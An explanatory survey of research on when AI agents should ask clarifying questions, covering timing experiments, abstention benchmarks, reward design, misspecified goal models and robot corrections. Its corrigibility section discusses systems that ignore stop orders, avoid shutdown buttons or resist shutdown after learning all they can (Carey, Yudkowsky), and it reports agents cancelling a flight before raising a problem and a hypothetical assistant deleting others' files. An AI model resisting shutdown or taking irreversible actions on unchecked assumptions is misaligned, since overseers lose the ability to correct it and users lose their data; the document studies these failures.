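In Ask2Decide, the agent can ask all its questions before anyone acts on the plan. In many long tasks the agent acts as it goes, so an answer can arrive too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose value.

In one experiment, agents worked on 84 tasks with some information missing. A message that seemed to come from the user supplied this information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model usually needs with full instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment separated the value of an answer from the agent's ability to notice that it needs one.

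The reasoning behind the experiment is that an answer can help only with work that doesn't already depend on a wrong assumption. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, then

value(t) ≤ value(0) × (1 − C(t)).

Missing information about the goal, such as what the agent should produce, affects nearly everything the agent does from the first step. A missing detail about an input, such as which data source to use, affects only some steps, and the agent may find it by exploring. Gulati and colleagues therefore expected that answers about the goal would lose their value sooner than answers about inputs.

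The table shows the share of tasks in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. The tool-use tasks take 6–20 actions, and the code repairs take 1–121.

| Task and missing information | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Tool use, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
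| Code repair, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. Answers about inputs helped less at first and lost their value more gradually. In code repair, agents that received an answer even at 90% of the run succeeded much more often than agents that never received one, perhaps because an agent can still rewrite its earlier code.

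Gulati and colleagues conclude that waiting until after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Their figures support this at most for inputs in tool-use tasks, where the success rate was 0.25 when the answer came 90% of the way through and 0.33 without an answer, and the code-repair results contradict it. The samples are also small. The injected-answer figures in the first row come from only 18 combinations of task and model. On a third group of tasks, set in a simulated office, timing had no clear effect, and even fully informed agents usually failed.

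In another 300 sessions on the office tasks, agents could ask whenever they wanted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The timing looks late for questions about the goal, but the evidence that late answers about the goal help little comes mainly from the tool-use tasks. All three models are about a year old.

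How long an agent can delay a question depends on which actions rely on the answer and whether the agent can undo them. On the shared drive, the assistant can ask about the drafts at any time before it deletes them. It could sort all the files first without making the answer less valuable.

### Asking instead of acting

An agent that knows when to ask a question must also wait for the answer before acting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version contains a single change, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or conflicting evidence, and the agent passes only if it refuses or asks for clarification.

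A pair counts as right only if the agent acts in the version that calls for action and holds back in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets none right. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the others. When an instruction was ambiguous about which action to take, the best model got only 53% of pairs right.

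Value of information implies that an agent should be more careful when a mistake would change something in the world, but the models showed little sign of this. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that required only a report.

Some agents raised a problem only after acting. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, when asking could no longer save the original booking. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence. Many agents therefore found the warning but failed to act on it.

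The benchmark scores refusals and questions as equally correct, and no user answers the questions. It therefore measures whether agents stop, but not whether they ask for the right information.

### Training an agent to ask

A trainer can reward a model for each question according to how much the reply helped. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this with a separate model, called a clarifier, that works alongside an agent in simulated customer service. After the agent uses a tool, for instance to look up an order, the clarifier reads the result and decides whether to ask the user something. If it does, its reward is

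R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)],

where the true goal is a text of L tokens, or pieces of words. Staying silent earns zero. The trainer already knows the goal and has the simulated user's reply, so it can calculate the gain from that particular exchange instead of averaging over possible answers, as BED-LLM does. The average reward rose to about 0.15 after 200 training steps, which means the exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more likely.

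The clarifier was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the agent's success rate from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and raised the rate to 17.8%. An agent that had the full instructions from the start succeeded 18.0% of the time, so almost all the failures that remained after training had causes other than missing instructions.

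Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. Part of this gain comes from a set of only 50 airline tasks, where the average improvement of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three tasks. In a separate test, success rose at first as the limit on questions increased, then levelled off or fell, possibly because irrelevant exchanges distracted the agent.

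In one of the paper's comparisons, the success rate fell to 12.8% without the second term of the reward. This is puzzling because the training method compares questions asked at the same point in the same conversation, and the second term is identical for all of them, so it should cancel out. The drop may be due to chance or to some other difference between the two versions.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a related method called CIGAsk. It trains a single model both to ask questions and to answer the original request. Its reward for a question compares how likely the correct final answer is with and without the user's reply:

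gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply).

CIGAsk gets these probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, whereas the customer-service clarifier scored its own questions, so its measure changed as it learned. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced the frozen copy with the model in training, accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about far fewer ambiguous requests.

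The gain can only reward questions that the model asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus for deciding correctly whether to ask:

| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request is ambiguous with probability p, asking earns 0.3 × (2p − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3p. Taken alone, the bonus encourages the model to ask whenever p is above one third. This threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would be trivial or disastrous, whereas under the net value rule that Dong and colleagues tested, it would depend on the stakes.

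The main test used questions about financial tables, and about 16% of the questions were ambiguous. In one example, a user asked for an operating loss carryforward without saying which year. A model prompted to ask for clarification requested "more context", and when the user restated the request, it gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

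The next table shows what each part of the reward contributed for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

| Reward for questions | Accuracy | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
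| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, while the gain made its questions more useful. The full method still asks for clarification on about 26% of clear requests. Because only 16% of requests are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of its clarifications are unnecessary. Accuracy doesn't reflect the burden of these extra questions because the simulated user, GPT-4o, answers them all.

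Li, Wu and Meng trained each configuration only once. Their method also relies on annotators' judgment to label which training requests are ambiguous. They acknowledge that they have not tested it with people or with less cooperative simulated users. If people often withhold the missing fact, a good question may receive no reward in training.

### Written rules and deployed agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a case much like the shared drive. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent such mistakes, the document tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to a qualitative version of value of information.

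The rules don't require an agent to ask about every gap. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says agents should fill in missing details themselves while limiting side effects, favouring reversible actions and avoiding unpleasant surprises. For the shared drive, this would mean choosing a sorting order without asking and taking more care over the drafts. OpenAI describes the rules as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do.

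Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

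Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to ask for approval before acting. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the data are from late 2025 and early 2026.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It takes the fact that Claude asks more often on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as a planning mode may also affect the numbers. The study counts questions but doesn't measure whether the answers changed what Claude did, so it can't show whether Claude asks more useful questions than the agents in Ask2Decide.

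In 32% of the interruptions, people gave Claude missing technical context or a correction. An earlier question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but others probably corrected mistakes that Claude could not have prevented by asking.

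## When the true goal is not among the hypotheses

If the overseer wants something the assistant never considered, the assistant can ask well-chosen questions, get truthful answers, update correctly on each one and still become certain of the wrong goal. Statisticians would call the assistant's model misspecified because none of its hypotheses describes the overseer correctly.

### How a wrong model becomes certain

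Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other. If an answer had a probability of 0.02 under one goal and 0.01 under another, it doubles the odds of the first goal relative to the second, even though it was unlikely under both. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so they can't all fall, even if none of the goals fits the answer well.

Over many answers, the probability gathers on the goal whose predictions come closest to the overseer's real behaviour. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

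D(g) = Σₐ P*(a) log₂ [P*(a) / P(a | g)],

where P* gives the true probabilities of the answers. Starting from even odds, n independent answers typically leave the odds in favour of goal g over goal h at about 2 to the power n × [D(h) − D(g)]. The true goal has a divergence of zero, so it wins if it is in the hypothesis space. Otherwise the goal with the smallest divergence wins, however large that divergence is.

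Suppose the assistant asks about 50 files, one at a time, and the user agrees to delete 25 of them. The assistant considers only two goals. Under one, the user would agree to each deletion with probability 0.7, and under the other with probability 0.2. Both are clearly wrong, but the first is closer. After 50 answers, the odds in its favour are (0.21/0.16)²⁵, or about 900 to 1.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under some technical conditions, beliefs concentrate in this way for a very broad class of models. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition is not enough.

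If two wrong goals are equally close, chance can determine which one the system favours. Suppose the user again agrees half the time on average, and the two goals predict agreement rates of 60% and 40%. A typical run of 100 answers might contain 55 agreements and 45 refusals, which gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of the first goal. Another run could favour the second just as strongly. Biologists have met a similar problem when inferring evolutionary trees from large genetic datasets. According to the editorial *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, the analysis can give increasing support to an incorrect tree, because confidence rises faster than accuracy.

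An assistant has less reason to ask questions as it becomes more certain of the user's goal. A question's expected information gain cannot exceed the remaining entropy over goals, and its value of information cannot exceed the value of perfect information. Both limits are zero once a single goal has all the probability, so the assistant stops asking whether or not that goal is correct.

### Only my own files

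Suppose the shared drive belongs to a team, and by "tidy the drive" the user meant only their own files. All four goals the assistant is considering cover every old draft, regardless of whose it is.

The assistant asks Q3, whether anyone still needs the old drafts. The user takes this to mean their own drafts and truthfully says no. The assistant then assigns zero probability to the goals in which someone needs the drafts. It expects +10 from deleting the drafts, and any further question about them scores zero on both criteria. So it deletes every old draft on the drive, including the colleagues', and the real result is −50.

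Allowing for mistakes in the answers doesn't help. The table shows the assistant's beliefs as the user keeps saying no, when the assistant expects 10% of answers to be wrong.

| Answers so far | Probability that someone needs the drafts | Expected utility of deleting | Information gain from asking again | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 4 | 0.211 bits | 3.6 |
| One "no" | 0.012 | 9.27 | 0.030 bits | 0 |
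| Two "no"s | 0.001 | 9.92 | 0.003 bits | 0 |

After a single "no", asking again has no value, because a "yes" would only bring the probability back to 0.1, where the assistant would still delete the drafts. The real utility of deleting them is −50 in every row.

The gap in the hypothesis space is small. Suppose the assistant had started with a 5% probability that the user meant only their own files, and had expected such a user to answer "no" to Q3. After hearing "no", it would raise that probability to 5.5%. Asking "Do you mean only your own files?" has no value when the prior is zero, but here its value would be 0.055 × 50 ≈ 2.8, which exceeds its burden of 1.

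### A push the robot cannot explain

Roboticists have studied the same failure with physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot arm to change how it moves. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an arm carries a cup towards a table and a woman pushes it away from her body. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. Her push happens to change the distance from the table too, so the robot infers that she wants the cup carried closer to the table.

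The standard method updates the robot's weights θ by

θ_new = θ − α(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned),

where Φ adds up the features along a path and α sets the size of the step. Any change in a known feature therefore counts as something the person wanted. An earlier remedy, described in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), updates only the feature that changed most. This reduces accidental learning about other features, but it still teaches the robot something false if the feature the person cared about is missing.

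Bobu and colleagues instead estimate whether any of the robot's features can explain the push. They assume that people don't waste effort. If the woman had wanted the cup closer to the table, she would have pushed it straight down, so a mostly sideways push is a poor way to achieve that aim. The robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount and compares it with the actual push u:

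β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where k is the number of joints it controls. For an arm with seven joints, suppose the gentlest push has a squared size of 1. A nearly direct push of 1.5 gives β = 7, while a sideways push of 26 gives β = 0.14.

The researchers collected corrections from people who had been told what to correct, and used them to learn which values of β are typical when the robot's hypotheses include the relevant feature and when they don't. The robot then multiplies its update by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to the probability that the correction concerns a feature in its hypotheses. If that probability is zero, the robot doesn't update on the push.

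In a test of this, 12 people corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot had the feature that participants needed to correct in two of the four tasks. When the feature was missing, the cautious method ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than the standard one. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so caution did not noticeably slow learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method, but they did not think the robot understood them better or completed the task better. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

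### When a wrong goal fits well

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief about the person's goal and about β, which now measures how reliably the person's behaviour follows that goal. If the most likely β is low for every goal, none of the goals explains the behaviour well, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

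Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The results varied with what people were trying to show:

- When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right goal with high confidence.
- When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its beliefs were spread over all the goals at low confidence, as intended.
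- From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well away from the laptop. The robot confidently concluded from these that the person wanted to protect the laptop.
- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature rewarded dropping it to table height at once, so a single demonstration looked like a poor fit even though the robot had the right goal.

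The third result most resembles the shared drive case. The person wanted something outside the model, but a goal inside the model would have led to almost the same behaviour. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again, because some of the paths passed close to the laptop. An assistant that gets a single "no" about the drafts lacks this kind of varied evidence, and repeating the question would not provide it.

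Bobu and colleagues consider this their biggest limitation. They expect it to get worse as hypothesis spaces become more expressive, because some wrong goal will then nearly always fit. Their method also can't tell whether low confidence comes from a missing goal or from a mistaken assumption about how people behave. The fourth result shows how easily such a mistaken assumption can arise.

### Teaching the missing feature

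Learning less avoids false lessons but leaves the gap in place. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use the warning to start a different kind of question. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature:

1. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. This movement is a feature trace, and the robot asks for several.
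2. The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker along each trace. It trains a small neural network on pairs of positions, using the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for imperfect movements.
3. It adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero.
4. It returns to the correction it couldn't explain and updates its weights again.

Each trace contains a lot of information because every ordered pair of its positions gives a comparison. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 positions, or 741 pairs, so ten traces of that length give 7,410 comparisons. In three tasks with a real arm and an expert teacher, the method learned rewards closer to the true one than a neural network trained on full demonstrations did.

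Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

However, the researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can work out for themselves what a robot is missing. Nearly all the participants were men, and all had a technical background. Bobu and colleagues add that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach by moving a robot's arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* makes teaching more flexible because people can also create traces by moving objects around the robot.

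*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a later account of the method, uses the same trigger, so the robot asks for a new feature only if its existing features fail to explain what the person did. In the shared drive example, this trigger would not go off, because the user's "no" perfectly fits one of the assistant's candidate goals.

### Whether a mistaken system would obey

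The user might still notice the files disappearing and type "stop". If the assistant treats this order only as evidence about the drafts, it may carry on. Suppose it gives the order the same 10% chance of error as an answer to Q3. The "stop" then cancels out the earlier "no", and the probability that someone needs the drafts returns to 0.1. Deleting them is worth 4 again, so the assistant continues.

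*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice in a simple model. A person gives orders and sometimes makes mistakes, while a robot infers the person's preferences from the orders and decides whether to follow each one. If the robot's model is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the person is imperfect.

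The argument changes if the robot's model is missing features. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. An order that depends on a missing feature looks like a mistake to such a robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred in the safer direction by obeying more often than a robot with the correct model, and they still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

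They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, such as ten rounds. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone, then checks whether those weights would lead it to choose the ordered action. If they often wouldn't, its features are probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

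The test can detect the user's real goal on the shared drive only if the user gives the right kind of order. Suppose the assistant's only feature for the drafts is the fraction it deletes, and half of the drafts belong to the user. If the weight on this feature is positive, the best plan is to delete all the drafts, and if it is negative, the best plan is to delete none. The order "delete only mine" means deleting half, which no positive or negative weight can explain, so the test counts it as a warning. It doesn't count the answer "no, nobody needs them" as a warning.

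*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out a similar flaw in the test. Suppose a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad version. When the person repeatedly chooses the good one, the model counts every choice as correctly predicted, so the robot passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. An assistant that doesn't distinguish "my drafts" from "everyone's drafts" makes the same kind of error.

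Carey mainly challenges the idea that uncertainty about the goal makes a system willing to accept shutdown. The idea comes from assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI system tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. A system with a correct model can infer from a shutdown order that its plan is probably bad, so it has a reason to comply.

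In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The unknown θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. A faulty system calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so it ignores any order to stop. With probability 0.05, the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the result is −50. This outcome contributes −2.5 to the expected value of using the system, which is therefore negative because no other outcome is worth more than 2.

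If the system shuts down automatically when ordered to, using it can be worthwhile. For example, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough reward makes a working system shut down too. A reward that exactly offsets what the system would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off.

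Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. In a related approach, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a system maximising a single reward cannot meet all of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind. It proposes using several rewards in a fixed order of priority, so that the system considers safety, including obedience to shutdown, before the task. With such a rule, the assistant would stop deleting files when told to, whatever it believed about the drafts, but the user would have to notice the deletions in time.

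### Deference after the last question

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes an objection that doesn't depend on programming errors. *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a system that is unsure of its true goal and believes that people know more about it. Such a system could avoid shutdown, learn what people know and then pursue the goal itself, even though its uncertainty seems to be a reason to let them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown earlier so that it can act later.

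In the shared drive example, the assistant has reason to defer only while it believes the user has information it lacks. Before it asks Q3, letting the user decide about the drafts is worth 9 and acting alone is worth 4. The difference of 5 is the value of Q3. If the user answers "no" and the assistant fully trusts that answer, both options are worth 10, and even a slight delay from deferring makes acting alone look better.

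A system kept permanently uncertain, so that nothing people do could reveal the true goal, would have no reason to treat their decisions as better than its own. Because it couldn't resolve its uncertainty, it would also average over the possible goals and act as if that average were its goal.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped develop assistance games, replied to this objection in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argues that the objection assumes a system certain of a very bad goal, which could only happen if its designers gave the true goal a probability of zero. A system that starts with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it still had something to learn. He adds that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people might still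 get 99.9% of the value they wanted.

Yudkowsky answers that a system stops exploring when gathering more information is no longer worthwhile, which happens well before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would lead to a goal far from what they value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is ultimately about whether a system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

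Systems that work from a short list of goals normally assign zero probability to the true goal, because nobody can list everything a user might mean. Russell's hope that a nearly correct goal will give nearly all the value is reasonable in some cases, but it depends on where the two goals differ. In the shared-drive example, the assistant's goal matches the user's in every respect except whose files are involved, and acting on it yields a value of −50. Russell's point about broad priors is stronger, since Milli and colleagues also found that adding features made robots more obedient. The experiments with robot arms cannot test Yudkowsky's more extreme conclusion that an advanced system would actively resist shutdown.

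### A catch-all hypothesis

If nobody can list every goal, the assistant could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Suppose this catch-all has a prior of 0.05. An answer then arrives that the catch-all gives a probability of 0.5 and every named goal gives only 0.05. The catch-all's probability rises to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34.

A second answer that fits equally badly would raise it to 0.84. The assistant would then have good reason to stop and ask what it had missed. The method for physical corrections works similarly. A low β also makes the robot expect almost any behaviour, so a low β becomes more probable when every known goal predicts badly.

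On the shared drive, however, the answer looks ordinary. The four named goals together give a 90% probability to "no, nobody needs the drafts". The catch-all makes no particular prediction, so it gives the answer 0.5. Its probability falls from 0.05 to

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.855) ≈ 0.028.

The assistant now thinks it is less likely to have missed something, just before it makes its mistake. If it assumes that deleting the drafts would be worth −50 under the catch-all, deletion still has an expected utility of about 8.3. The catch-all would have needed a prior above 26% to prevent the deletion, and an assistant with that much doubt would also hold back from many harmless actions.

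A catch-all can still keep an assistant careful about drastic actions, even when the answers don't surprise it. Here, the catch-all's remaining probability of 0.028 makes a question that would fully reveal any missing goal worth 0.028 × 50 ≈ 1.4, instead of zero. If the possible loss were 500, the assistant would leave the drafts alone unless it could ask.

These figures depend on the assistant's guesses about how likely each answer is, and how bad each action would be, under a goal it can't describe. It has little basis for either guess. A catch-all that spreads its probability evenly over 20 answers gives each only 0.05, so in the first example it would have gained nothing. The assistant also can't tell what to ask just from knowing that something is missing.

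### Open questions and "none of these"

A "none of these" option helps only if the question concerns the part of the goal that the assistant has misunderstood. Suppose the user is thinking only of their own files and the assistant does not realize this. If the assistant asks whether to sort by date, by client or neither, the user picks date or client. If it asks whether anyone needs the drafts and adds "none of these", the user still says no. Neither answer reveals the misunderstanding, because both questions make sense for the user's own files.

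An open question such as "Is there anything here I should leave alone?" has a better chance, because the assistant doesn't need to have thought of the answer. Open questions also worked well in the earlier study of news preferences, but people there were describing their own tastes. On the shared drive, the user has to realise that the assistant might touch other people's files, and someone who assumes "tidy the drive" means their own files may reply "no, go ahead".

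A study with a real robot arm suggests that people need some help finding the gap. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot first looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. Wide variation may mean that the person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

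Twelve people responded to three kinds of request. The figures are average changes in the quality of the learned behaviour, as a fraction of the range from worst to best.

| Request | Change |
|---|---|
| More demonstrations, with no explanation | −0.018 |
| More demonstrations, after watching the robot perform the task | −0.016 |
| More demonstrations, after the robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

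Only naming the feature helped, and the effect was small. Part of the advantage may come from the learning method, which gave extra weight to the named feature only in the third condition. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. In ordinary use, it could name only features already on its list, so the method is a good remedy for neglected features but not for features missing from the list.

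In the second row, watching the robot was no more useful than an unexplained request, which suggests that users may not spot a problem as soon as they see what an assistant plans to do. A written plan may be easier to check than a movement, especially if it mentions details that the assistant considers unimportant. The user has a good chance of noticing the mistake if the assistant writes "I'm about to delete 340 drafts from six people's folders", but not if it writes "I'm about to delete the old drafts". The assistant can report whose folders the files are in without any hypothesis about why this matters.

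If the user objects, the assistant should cancel the deletion, add the new goal to its list, and reconsider earlier answers, as the robots with feature traces do after learning a new feature. It would then find that the "no" about the drafts fits "tidy everything" and "tidy only my files" equally well. If it kept its old conclusion and only skipped the six folders, it might make the same mistake with the next group of files.

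None of these questions is certain to reveal the user's real goal, so it also matters what the assistant does when it is confident. Moving the drafts to a recycle bin would reduce the loss from 50 to 2. But an assistant that assigns all its probability to the wrong goal would not favor the recycle bin, because it calculates an expected value of +10 either way. Its designers would have to make reversible actions the default, whatever the assistant believes about the drafts.

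## How choosing questions can amplify a model's errors

A system that chooses its own questions relies on its model both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answers. If the model is wrong, its questions can miss the cases that would reveal the mistake, and the system then misreads the answers it gets.

### Two ends of a curve

Suppose a chatbot is learning how satisfied a user is with answers of different lengths. Length x runs from −1 for the shortest answers to 1 for the longest. The user's true satisfaction is −x², so they like medium-length answers best. The chatbot assumes that satisfaction is a linear function of length.

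For a straight line, the D-optimal design puts half the questions at each end. The user rates both the shortest and the longest answers −1, so the chatbot learns a flat line at −1. Its mean squared error over all lengths is the average of (1 − x²)², which is 8/15, or about 0.53. If the chatbot had spread its questions evenly, it would have learned a flat line at −1/3. Its error would then be the average of (x² − 1/3)², which is 4/45, or about 0.09, one sixth as large.

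Any straight line has an error of at least 4/45, so this part of the error comes from interpreting the answers with the wrong model. The choice of questions adds another 4/9, five times as much.

The chatbot can't detect the error because its line passes exactly through every answer. Asking more questions doesn't help either, since the best design for a linear model doesn't depend on the answers. If the questions were evenly spread, the ratings would run from −1 at the ends to 0 in the middle, and any straight line would clearly fit poorly.

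The example follows Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, who proposed assuming that a model is always wrong to some extent. They separated the "variance error" that comes from noisy measurements from the "bias error" that comes from an inadequate model. When an experimenter fits a straight line to a quadratic curve with a balanced design, both errors depend only on how widely the questions are spread. If s is their root-mean-square distance from the centre, the chatbot's total error after N answers with noise variance σ² is

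(s⁴ − 2s²/3 + 1/5) + (σ²/N)(1 + 1/(3s²)).

The first bracket is the bias error, which is smallest at s = 0.58. The rest is the variance error, which keeps falling as s grows. Box and Draper calculated the value of s that best balances the two.

| Errors at the best design | Best spread s |
|---|---|
| Variance error only | As wide as possible |
| Variance error four times the bias error | 0.72 |
| Equal | 0.62 |
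| Bias error only | 0.58 |

Even when noise causes most of the error, the best design is close to the one that would be best with no noise. Box and Draper suggested that an experimenter who has to ignore either noise or the model's own error might do better to ignore noise. In the chatbot example with σ = 1, even with only two questions, it is better to place them at ±0.58 than at the ends of the range.

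Two clusters of questions at ±0.58 give as small a bias error as an even spread, but they can't reveal the curve. Box and Draper therefore also required a design to have a good chance of exposing a poor fit. Smith's 1918 compromise, in which the chatbot asks half its questions at the ends and spreads the other half evenly, would meet this requirement because the answers in the middle show that the line is wrong. Its bias error is 0.2.

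### Questions that differ from later cases

Statisticians call the mismatch in this example covariate shift. The cases a system asks about have a different distribution from the cases it meets later, although the same relationship holds in both. Covariate shift does little harm when the model is correct. If the relationship is a straight line, for example, a system can learn it from cases at the two ends. But if the model assumes a straight line and the relationship isn't one, the system will learn a wrong line, and which one it learns depends on the cases it asks about.

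Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the resulting error into three parts. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best approximation the model allows and f̂ for what the system has learned. Averaged over later cases, the error is

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The three parts are the misspecification bias, the estimation bias and the interaction between them. For the chatbot that asks only at the ends, these are 4/45, 4/9 and 0. The interaction vanishes in linear regression, but in other models the two errors can reinforce or partly cancel each other. Suppose the best model's prediction for one case is 1 too high and the learned model's prediction is 0.6 lower than that. The learned model's squared error is then 0.4² = 0.16, although the first two parts add up to 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. Averaged over all later cases, however,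 the error can't fall below the misspecification bias, because f̄ is by definition the best the model can do.

The system can't calculate these parts without knowing the truth, so Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a system that picks the best-fitting of |F| candidate models after n answers:

error ≤ C × [B² + 224y² log(|F|/δ) / (3n) − 2A].

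C measures covariate shift. It is the largest ratio of a case's frequency later to its frequency among the questions. B is the largest gap between the best model and the truth, and y bounds the size of all the values. A is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the questions. This version applies when A is negative, and the constants are smaller when A is positive.

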